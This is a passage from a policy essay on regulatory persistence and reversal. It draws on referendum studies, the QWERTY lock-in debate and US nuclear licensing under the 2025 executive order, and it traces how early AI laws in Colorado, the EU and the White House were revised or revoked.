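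Uncertainty can also lead firms to vote for a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose ten firms know that they will gain 9 each. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 9 and seventy will lose 2, but none knows which group it is in. Each of the ninety expects to gain about 0.4, so all 100 vote yes, and seventy regret it. Those seventy now know that they lost and can vote to reverse the reform. Firms that reject a reform never learn how they would have fared, so in this model they keep rejecting it, even if it would have helped most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik's reasoning would also imply that repeal is easiest while firms still remember how they fared before the rule, which fits the higher rate of repeals in a law's first ten years.

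Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, a reply to an earlier paper with the same main title, disputes that uncertainty favours existing policy overall. In a simplified case where all winners gain the same amount, all losers lose the same amount, and nobody knows which they will be, uncertainty defeats only policies that would lower total income. Ciccone also points out that once a reform passes, people move into the activities it favours and vote to keep it, including some who would have opposed it if they had known how it would affect them. This can happen even when they could move back at no cost. Uncertainty may therefore stop some reforms but help others pass and last.

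### The duty to give reasons

An agency can often withdraw its own rules without a vote in the legislature, but in the United States it has to justify doing so. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to comply mostly by installing automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981 the agency, by then under the Reagan administration, dropped the whole requirement, arguing that such belts might save few lives.

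The agency lost because it had never considered keeping only the airbag requirement. The Supreme Court held that courts must apply the same standard of review when an agency withdraws a rule as when it makes one. Carmakers had asked for the lighter review that applies when an agency declines to make a rule. Four justices dissented in part. Pierce (2026), an administrative law scholar who wants the Court to maintain a strong duty to explain such changes, recounts that one of them, William Rehnquist, thought a change of administration could be a legitimate reason for reassessing a rule. Rehnquist still agreed that the agency should have explained why it abandoned airbags.

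In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must explain the change more fully if it contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. In 2020 the Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending deportation protections for people who had entered the country illegally as children, partly because officials had not properly weighed how far those people had built their lives around the protections. Reliance tends to grow with time, so an older policy may be harder to withdraw lawfully than a new one.

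The duty to give reasons slows an agency down but does not make a rule permanent. An agency that loses in court can try again with better evidence, and Congress can repeal a rule without giving any reasons. After *State Farm*, the government reconsidered and in 1984 issued a new version of the passive-restraint requirement. The duty also favors inaction, because an agency must give full reasons to make a rule but faces only light review if it declines to make one.

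### Technical standards and the QWERTY dispute

Economists explain why technical standards persist by increasing returns, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. In 1985 Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example. Its inventors arranged the letters in the 1870s, partly to keep the typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and manufacturers built what employers bought. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of work.

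Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance could lock in a standard. Suppose newcomers arrive in random order and choose between standards A and B, and each existing user adds 1 to a standard's value. If the two had equally many users, some newcomers would value A at 10 more than B, and others would value B at 10 more than A. At first everyone follows their own taste. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on its lead only grows. The order in which a few early users arrived determined which standard won, and A may be the worse one.

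Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy experiments had poor controls, and that Dvorak, who stood to profit from the new layout, was then the Navy's own expert on such studies. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They also argued more generally that if a rival standard is worth much more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by bringing people over, for example with discounts or free training. If it is worth less than the cost of switching, staying with the old standard is no mistake.

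"The Fable of the Keys" (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) is probably right that QWERTY is poor evidence that a market can get stuck with a bad standard. Its general argument, that the owner of a better standard can profit by promoting it, is weaker because nobody may own the better standard. The argument is weaker still when a government has written the existing standard into law, since private firms can't then persuade customers to abandon it. But a government can also order everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did in September 1967 when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight.

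Increasing returns apply to only some AI rules. A common format for marking synthetic images becomes more useful as more platforms can read it, but a duty to report safety tests to an agency is about equally useful however many companies it covers.

### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff also investigated why the results of close referendums last so long. According to *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of the referendum study, the explanation that best fits the data is that people lose interest. They usually put a measure on the ballot when interest in the issue is unusually high, so interest is likely to be lower afterwards. Few people then care enough to reopen the matter, so the result stands whether the measure passed or failed.

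This would explain why most of the failed measures that later became policy did so fairly soon after failing, while some of their supporters were still active. It also fits the fact that measures persisted less when they affected many people directly or had drawn heavy news coverage, since people were less likely to lose interest in them.

Freitas-Groff found less support for the rival explanations. If legal hurdles were the main cause, results should last longer in states where it is harder to get a measure onto the ballot, but there was little difference. Repeals were slightly rarer in states that require more than a simple majority, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. There was also no sign that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built their own support over time, as one would expect from Pierson's and Ciccone's accounts.

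Fernandez and Rodrik's model also fits the same data poorly. It implies that voters will reverse adoptions more often than rejections, but in the referendums, proposals that narrowly failed changed status more often than those that narrowly passed. Voters can learn from other states, which might explain the mismatch, but the model's mechanism does not seem to be the main reason these results lasted.

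Coate and Morris's explanation is harder to test this way. It requires only that one firm become willing to pay more for a policy than before, and that need not show up in public opinion. Coate and Morris do predict more persistence where a policy has led to more sunk investment, so the similarity of Freitas-Groff's results across subjects counts against investment as a general cause. But a policy's subject is only a rough indicator of how much investment it led to, and the data include too few measures on any one subject to show whether, say, pollution rules differ in how long they last. A licensing system that shelters a few companies may last for the reason Coate and Morris give, even if most referendum results last because people stopped thinking about them.

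The evidence for fading attention as an explanation is also partly indirect, because it relies on a model of how interest changes and on which explanation fits best. When asked whether the pattern would hold for federal regulations, Freitas-Groff could only guess that it broadly would.

If policies persist mainly for lack of attention, a prominent AI law that stays in the news should be easier to undo than the average policy, and an obscure reporting duty inside it should be harder. A proposal that fails while the public is worried about AI may also remain unadopted long after the worry passes. Freitas-Groff concludes that small numbers of people largely decide what lasts, by choosing whether to pursue a change. A company that pays every year to comply with a rule has a continuing reason to seek changes to it, which most members of the public lack.

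## Nuclear licensing in the United States

Opponents of early AI regulation often cite American nuclear power as a warning. They say the government wrote strict licensing rules while the technology was young, the rules stopped companies from building reactors, and nobody managed to remove them. The licensing system has lasted, and a company still needs a federal licence under a 1954 law to build a power reactor. It is much less clear whether the rules caused the industry's decline. Since May 2025, the federal government has been trying to rewrite most of them at once, which is a good test of how permanent they were.

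### An agency abolished, its rules kept

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could now own reactors if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1956 the commission issued its licensing rules, known as Part 50 after their place in the federal regulations. The rules required a company to get a construction permit before building a plant and an operating licence before running it. In 1957 Congress also required a public hearing and a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts.

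Under the two-step process, a company could finish a plant without knowing whether it would ever run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to help plan for an emergency evacuation.

By the early 1970s, few people trusted one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Its research and promotion work went to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, its licences and the licensing rules in Part 50. The AEC would count as terminated in a study of agency survival, but little would have changed for a utility with an application pending.

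### Rules written around one kind of reactor

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, traces this dominance to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and put most of its effort into light water. When the government wanted a civilian plant quickly, it adapted a naval design, and the plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to build a market. Experience from each order made light water a safer choice for the next, and by the time other designs were ready to compete, it was too far ahead for them to catch up.

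This is the process in Arthur's model of competing standards, with the Navy in place of the first few random adopters. Cowan also thought that light water was probably the inferior technology. That is harder to establish, because nobody built enough of the alternatives to gain comparable experience with them. Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, with long delays and large cost overruns, and then chose light water for its next plant. Canada had more success with heavy water.

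Regulation plays little part in Cowan's account of how light water reactors became dominant, but it matters more to what happened afterwards, because regulators wrote detailed rules for the reactors that companies were building. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission added general design criteria to Part 50 that set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Its later rule on emergency cooling assumed solid fuel in zirconium-alloy tubes, which could overheat if the water drained away. A reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes. Its developer had to work out with the agency which criteria applied, ask for exemptions from others, and pay the agency's hourly fees while its staff learned about the design.

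The rules allowed other designs. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, under Part 50, and its owner closed it in 1989 after years of breakdowns. In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, also under Part 50. These designs did face an extra burden, but there is no good estimate of how many designs it kept off the market. Cowan's account implies that most of them would have struggled to compete with light-water reactors anyway.

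### A radiation standard that can tighten by itself

The NRC bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, with no safe level:

extra risk = *k* × dose

*k* is often given as roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the standard unit of dose. The NRC limits the dose that a licensed plant may give a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year, about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources. At that dose, the model implies an extra risk of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If 20,000 people each received it, the model would predict one death, which no study could detect among the thousands of cancers those people would get anyway.

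The linear no-threshold model extrapolates from higher doses of radiation. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2006 and judged a linear model the most reasonable description of it, and a 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in three countries found that cancer deaths rose roughly in line with dose. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14300, therefore goes too far in dismissing the model as lacking a sound scientific basis, though some radiation scientists do think it exaggerates the harm of very small doses. In 2021 the NRC refused three petitions to abandon the model, so at least in that case it kept an old assumption after reconsidering it.

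If no dose is safe, doses below a fixed limit still do some harm. The NRC therefore also requires licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard known as ALARA. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and its cost, and both change. In its cost-benefit work, the NRC has valued avoiding one person-rem (a hundredth of a sievert received by one person) at $5,200. Suppose a shield would spare a plant's workers 10 person-rem over its lifetime. The benefit is worth $52,000, so an $80,000 shield is not reasonable. If a manufacturer later sells the shield for $40,000, it becomes reasonable, although the regulation has not changed. This is drift, as with the minimum wage, except that the rule gets stricter.

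Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney argue that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap, because regulators can treat any saving as money available for more protection. That would follow if "reasonable" meant "affordable", but a fixed dollar value per person-rem limits how much spending the standard can require, at least on paper. A cautious inspector or plant manager may still go beyond that limit. ALARA also applies mainly to doses from normal operation. Much of a plant's expense comes from protection against accidents, such as the containment building and the backup cooling systems, which separate rules require.

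### Whether regulation caused the decline

According to the White House order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to the agency. However, the NRC can license only the reactors that companies apply to build, and utilities ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978. When they applied again, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished two of them. Most of the other projects never reached construction because cheap natural gas made them hard to justify.

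Perhaps companies stopped applying because they expected regulation to make reactors too expensive. Studies of construction costs suggest that regulation was a substantial but partial cause of high costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. It uses overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American costs fell steeply for the earliest reactors, then nearly tripled among plants begun between about 1967 and 1972 and finished before 1979. South Korean costs fell by about half from the 1970s onward.

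Nuclear plant costs began rising before the NRC was created and before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Regulation may still have contributed, because the Atomic Energy Commission was already adding requirements in those years. Energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real cost per kilowatt of nuclear plants more than doubled between those completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978, and he attributed most of the increase to new safety requirements. He also found that the cost of coal plants rose by about two-thirds, partly because of pollution rules.

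The South Korean figures count against the view that licensing makes reactors unaffordable wherever a government adopts it, since South Korea borrowed American designs and much of the American rulebook. Its utility built the same few designs repeatedly, often with several reactors at one site, while American utilities ordered customised plants from many builders. A weakness of the Korean data is that they came from the utility, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler criticised the reliance on such figures in a 2017 reply. They also objected to the use of overnight cost, because it leaves out the interest that builds up during a long project.

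*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of American plants by component. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the opposite of what usually happens in manufacturing. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In recent projects, workers installed material at as little as a thirteenth of the rate the industry had expected. Regulation causes some of the soft costs, such as the time an engineer may spend documenting a weld or redesigning a pipe after a rule changes. The division between hardware and soft costs therefore doesn't separate builders' mistakes from regulators' demands.

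Growth in demand had also slowed by then. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and much more slowly after the oil crisis. Utilities had ordered plants for the old growth rate, in the way Collingridge described, and found that they didn't need them. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they had cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island. The accident then led to new requirements for plants that were half built, when changes are most expensive.

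High interest rates made every delay more expensive. At 12% a year, a dollar borrowed at the start of a project grows to about $2 of debt after six years and $3.10 after ten. If a new safety rule extends construction from six years to ten, the extra $1.10 results from both the rule and the interest rate, and no accounting method can divide it cleanly between them. Bad management also caused delays. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, engineers mixed up the diagrams for earthquake supports in the two reactors, which were mirror images. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio converted the site to coal after inspectors found widespread faults in the construction records.

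Regulation probably accounts for a large share of the rise in costs during the 1970s, and it made plants under construction especially risky to finance. Lighter rules still might not have kept the industry growing, because by 1980 utilities needed few new power stations of any kind.

### Reform before 2025

The NRC made its first large change to the process in 1989, with a set of rules called Part 52. A developer could now have a standard design certified in advance and then get a single licence to build and operate a plant. This dealt with the Shoreham problem by moving the main disputes to before construction.

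The Vogtle expansion in Georgia is the only project completed under Part 52. The NRC took about four years to license its two reactors. Construction lasted until 2023 for one and 2024 for the other, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started with unfinished designs and inexperienced suppliers, and the reactor's vendor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. Part 52 added to these difficulties because the NRC had approved the design in detail, so the builders had to request well over a hundred licence amendments to depart from it.

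Small reactors faced a similar mix of problems. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million developing its small light-water design and preparing its certification application. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first project because too few customers wanted its power at the rising price.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, capped some fees and told the NRC to create a licensing framework for advanced reactors (Electricity Forum, *US nuclear innovation act becomes law*). The resulting framework, Part 53, sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet in its own way. The NRC published the final version on 30 March 2026, seven years after the act but well ahead of the deadline at the end of 2027. Part 53 is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain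 in force beside it. By November 2026 nobody had applied under Part 53, according to an investment newsletter article, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). Eight months is a short time in this industry, but developers who had already spent years preparing for the old rules also had little reason to start again.

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 with support from both parties, changed the NRC's mission. The agency must now license nuclear energy efficiently and avoid unnecessarily limiting its use.

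### The 2025 order and its deadlines

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency was to publish proposed rules by 23 February 2026 and final rules by 23 November 2026. The new rules were to require a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on the continued operation of an existing one. The order also required the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to cut the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires.

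The NRC missed the first deadline. The earliest proposed rule in the agency's table, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, last updated on 12 March 2026, is dated 3 March. Most of the others were due in April, May or June, and many of those slipped again. For example, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports advanced reactors, listed a proposed rule on environmental reviews for January 2026 and a final rule for June, but the proposal came out in July.

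Part of the delay came from the White House. In February 2025 another of Trump's orders had required independent agencies to send significant rules to the president's budget office for review. This in effect added a veto point to a nuclear programme that the administration wanted to move quickly. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that by September 2026 one NRC rule, on credit ratings, had been waiting there for 358 days, and a proposal central to the nuclear order had been there for 46 days.

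The largest proposal, which appeared in July 2026, runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and covers nearly every stage of a plant's life. The NRC (2026) said the proposal would match the size of emergency planning zones to each design, extend the terms of renewed licences and let developers begin some site work earlier. A second broad proposal followed in September. Its changes include a more graded approach to earthquake requirements, more flexible licensing of control-room staff and less routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

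Neither proposal was final when the eighteen months ended. The table below shows the status of the main rules in early December 2026. The planned dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which gives the NRC's schedule as of 1 September.

| Rule | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, the optional path for any reactor type (begun before the order) | Final | Published 30 March 2026 |
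| Mandatory hearings | Final | In effect since 15 May 2026 |
| Use of Energy and War department reactor tests | Final | Announced 22 October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Final | Announced 30 October 2026 |
| Advisory committee | Direct final, could still be withdrawn | Due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Licensing of microreactors | Proposed | Final planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed | Final planned for 17 February 2027 |
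| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting (the 553-page proposal) | Proposed | Final planned for 26 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, decommissioning and reporting (the September proposal) | Proposed | Final planned for 31 March 2027 |

The NRC had also finished several smaller rules on fees, foreign ownership and its own procedures, and one that attached conditional expiry dates to some regulations. But the October rule on reactor tests was the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It came a month before all the rules were due.

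That rule is also milder than the order. Trump had told the NRC to review only new risks in designs the Energy or War department had already tested, not risks those departments had addressed. Under the NRC's final text, a developer may cite the earlier approval as evidence but must still explain how it satisfies NRC requirements and account for any differences in the design or site. The second October rule sorts contested hearings into three tracks and aims to finish most of them in about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) notes that the rule leaves the standards for getting a licence unchanged.

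The November rule on the advisory committee shows the limits of an agency's power to undo earlier requirements. Congress created the committee by statute, so the NRC cannot abolish it or end its review of applications for new plants. But the NRC can take away the extra work it has given the committee over the years, such as reviewing every licence renewal. Gayed reports estimated savings of 87.5 review hours and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals, which are tiny amounts for a power station. The NRC used a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes it expects nobody to oppose, and must withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections. Comments were open until 17 December.

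Compulsory hearings have the same legal protection. In April 2026 the NRC could make them more flexible, but it still had to hold one even if nobody opposed the licence, a requirement dating from 1957. On 3 December, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Act includes four nuclear bills, listed in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, and one of them changes hearing procedures. The version of that bill that a House subcommittee approved in July made uncontested hearings optional, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*.

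### How much one industry can show

The core of the system, the requirement that a company obtain a federal licence before it builds, has lasted more than seventy years. Nobody with the power to end it is trying to. Trump's order and the 2019 and 2024 acts all called for faster licensing but kept the requirement, so it is not locked in. Lock-in better describes the light-water criteria and the uncontested hearings, which survived for decades after their drawbacks were well known.

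The industry's decline may help explain why the licensing rules for new reactors survived. From 1978 until the 2000s, hardly anyone wanted to build a reactor in the United States, so few had a reason to spend money on changing those rules. Many companies had a stake in the rules for plants already in operation, and the NRC revised those considerably in the same period. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies last when people stop paying attention. The usual account, in which the rules caused the decline, may therefore have cause and effect partly reversed. The rules for new reactors began to change when growing demand for electricity, including from AI companies, revived interest in building them.

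If the NRC keeps to its schedule, it will have rewritten most of its regulations in under two years, which is fast for the agency but four months past the deadline. A later commission could reverse the changes if it gave reasons. Some in Congress want to prevent that, as do critics who complained that the old rules were too hard to undo. Nucleation Capital's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026*, an investor's summary of a pending bill, describes an attempt to put the order's licensing deadlines into statute so that they survive a change of president.

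Nuclear power is a poor basis for generalising about early regulation. A reactor costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and may run for sixty or eighty more, so a company can rarely change its product when the rules change. Accidents can force people out of whole districts, and the fuel technology can also serve weapons programmes. People also choose the example because it went badly. Congress imposed federal licensing on aviation in 1926, when commercial flying was barely established, and aircraft makers supported the law because they thought safer planes would attract passengers. Certification is still compulsory, and aviation has grown into an enormous industry. Generalising from aviation would suggest that early licensing lasts and does little harm, but that conclusion would also rest on a single example.

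## What has happened to the first AI laws and orders

Governments began adopting broad AI rules in late 2023, and by December 2026 they had changed most of the best-known ones. President Trump revoked the main American order, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act. So far, early AI rules have not been hard to change. But parts of most of them survive, and one figure that first appeared in the revoked order is now in the laws of three states.

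| Rule | Adopted | Main duties | What changed | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Developers of the largest models report training and safety tests to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Its compute threshold, and the safety institute founded alongside it |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Companies guard against discrimination by AI in important decisions | Legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 | Notices, correction of data, human review |
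| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Bans on some uses, checks on high-risk systems, duties for general-purpose models | Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 | The overall structure, the bans, the general-purpose rules |
| US chip export rule | January 2025 | Limits on sales of AI chips to most countries | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Older controls on sales to China |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | No major change | The whole law |
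| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar to California's | Legislators rewrote its definitions in March 2026 | The main duties |

### Colorado starts again

Colorado's 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Businesses disliked it from the start, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it.

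Legislators then spent two years trying to revise the Act. A special session in August 2025 only delayed it, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court over the law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The legislature was deliberating on a replacement bill on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The bill passed on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later.

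The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares its duties with those of the 2024 Act. A developer makes an automated system, and a deployer uses it to make decisions about people.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to protect people from it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies and courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
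| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme | No duty |
| Impact assessments | Deployers must complete one every year and after major changes | No duty |
| Reporting discrimination | Companies must tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it | No duty, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Information for deployers | Developers must describe uses, risks, training data and testing | Developers must describe uses, limitations and types of training data, and give notice of major updates |
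| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Deployers must give the main reasons | Deployers must describe the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days |
| Correcting personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review | Required where technically feasible | Required where "commercially reasonable" |
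| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

The 2026 Act drops nearly everything that would have made companies look for discrimination before it harmed someone, but keeps most of the duties that help people find out how a company made a decision and challenge it. A rejected job applicant can still correct false data and ask for a human to review the decision. The employer, however, no longer has to check each year whether its software unfairly rejects some groups.

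The new law covers more technology than the old one because it applies to any technology that uses personal data and computation to influence these decisions, whether or not anyone would call it AI. It also has many exemptions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists accommodations for health providers, insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices that were missing or less developed in the 2024 Act. The firm also points to a new rule that voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for its own discrimination.

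Parts of a rule can persist separately, and Colorado kept the enforcer, replaced the wording and cut the function roughly in half. A dataset of repeals would count the 2024 Act as repealed, although the same senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both the Act and its replacement. The outcome fits Ragusa's account of why outright repeals fail. A simple repeal would have left Colorado with no such law, which many legislators did not want. A replacement gave them plenty to bargain over, and it passed with broad support from both parties.

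Joseph Dunne, in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), partly credits President Trump's December 2025 order, which threatened to withhold federal money, with getting several states, including Colorado, to narrow their laws. The order may have added pressure, but Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the Act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The replacement may also change. xAI's lawsuit is still pending and could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

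### The EU moves its deadlines

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on certain uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed that August. The heaviest duties, for high-risk systems, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies selling such systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep detailed records, arrange human oversight and show that the system complies with the law before putting it on the market.

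In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Lawmakers split off the AI part and passed it quickly. That part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for judging loan applications, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. Providers of generative systems already on sale before August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the systems' output as synthetic.

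According to the regulation, the delay was mainly due to a lack of preparation. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance, and many national governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The lawmakers judged that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. Failing to agree would also have been awkward, because the duties would then have started anyway, without the standards.

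Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, still began as scheduled on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). On the same day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also widened the powers of the Commission's AI Office and banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

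In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's problems lie in its design. The unfinished standards have to cover fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that works in one may be close to meaningless in another. Companies whose products also fall under other EU laws need assessors qualified under all of them, and few exist. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027.

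The law firm Heuking (2026) agrees that the Act's basic structure is unchanged, including its sorting of systems by risk. But "cosmetic" is too strong. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime and into its own product law, and it narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many other products count as high-risk. It also requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, duties that companies need not meet twice because another product law already protects people equally well. These changes are substantial for a maker of industrial robots. Raposo is more convincing about the standards, because the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

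Other critics, including experts and members of the European Parliament who spoke to Euronews (2025), regretted that the EU was weakening protections it had adopted only a year earlier. Soares (2026) argues in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that postponing the duties for high-risk systems lets more systems escape them, perhaps permanently, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt.

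The final text supports this concern. A company that sells even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. In November 2027, for example, a company could launch a program that screens job applicants and then sell it for years under this exemption. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch the program before August 2026 to qualify. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but it gives companies a reason not to change old designs. The 2024 Act did require systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030, regardless of when they went on sale, so the exemption leaves a larger gap for private uses. A later parliament could bring the high-risk duties forward again, but that alone would not end the exemption for systems already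 on sale.

### Orders and rules from the White House

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training very large models to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this with only a signature, without a vote in Congress or any duty to explain the change to a court.

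The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department founded soon after Biden's order, fared better. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on standards, national security and American competitiveness. The center still tests models and has since signed evaluation agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It would count as a survivor under the criteria in Lewis's study of federal agencies, because it stayed in the same place and kept much of its work.

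The Biden administration's last major AI rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, lasted even less time. It came out in January 2025 and would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department could move quickly because export controls are largely exempt from the court review that saved the airbag rule in *State Farm*. The controls on chip sales to China, which date from October 2022, stayed in place, although the Trump administration later allowed some sales they had blocked.

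Trump revoked Biden's order easily, but sixteen months later he was acting on part of the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. On 1 June the White House issued a new order on the security of advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

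### A placeholder that became law

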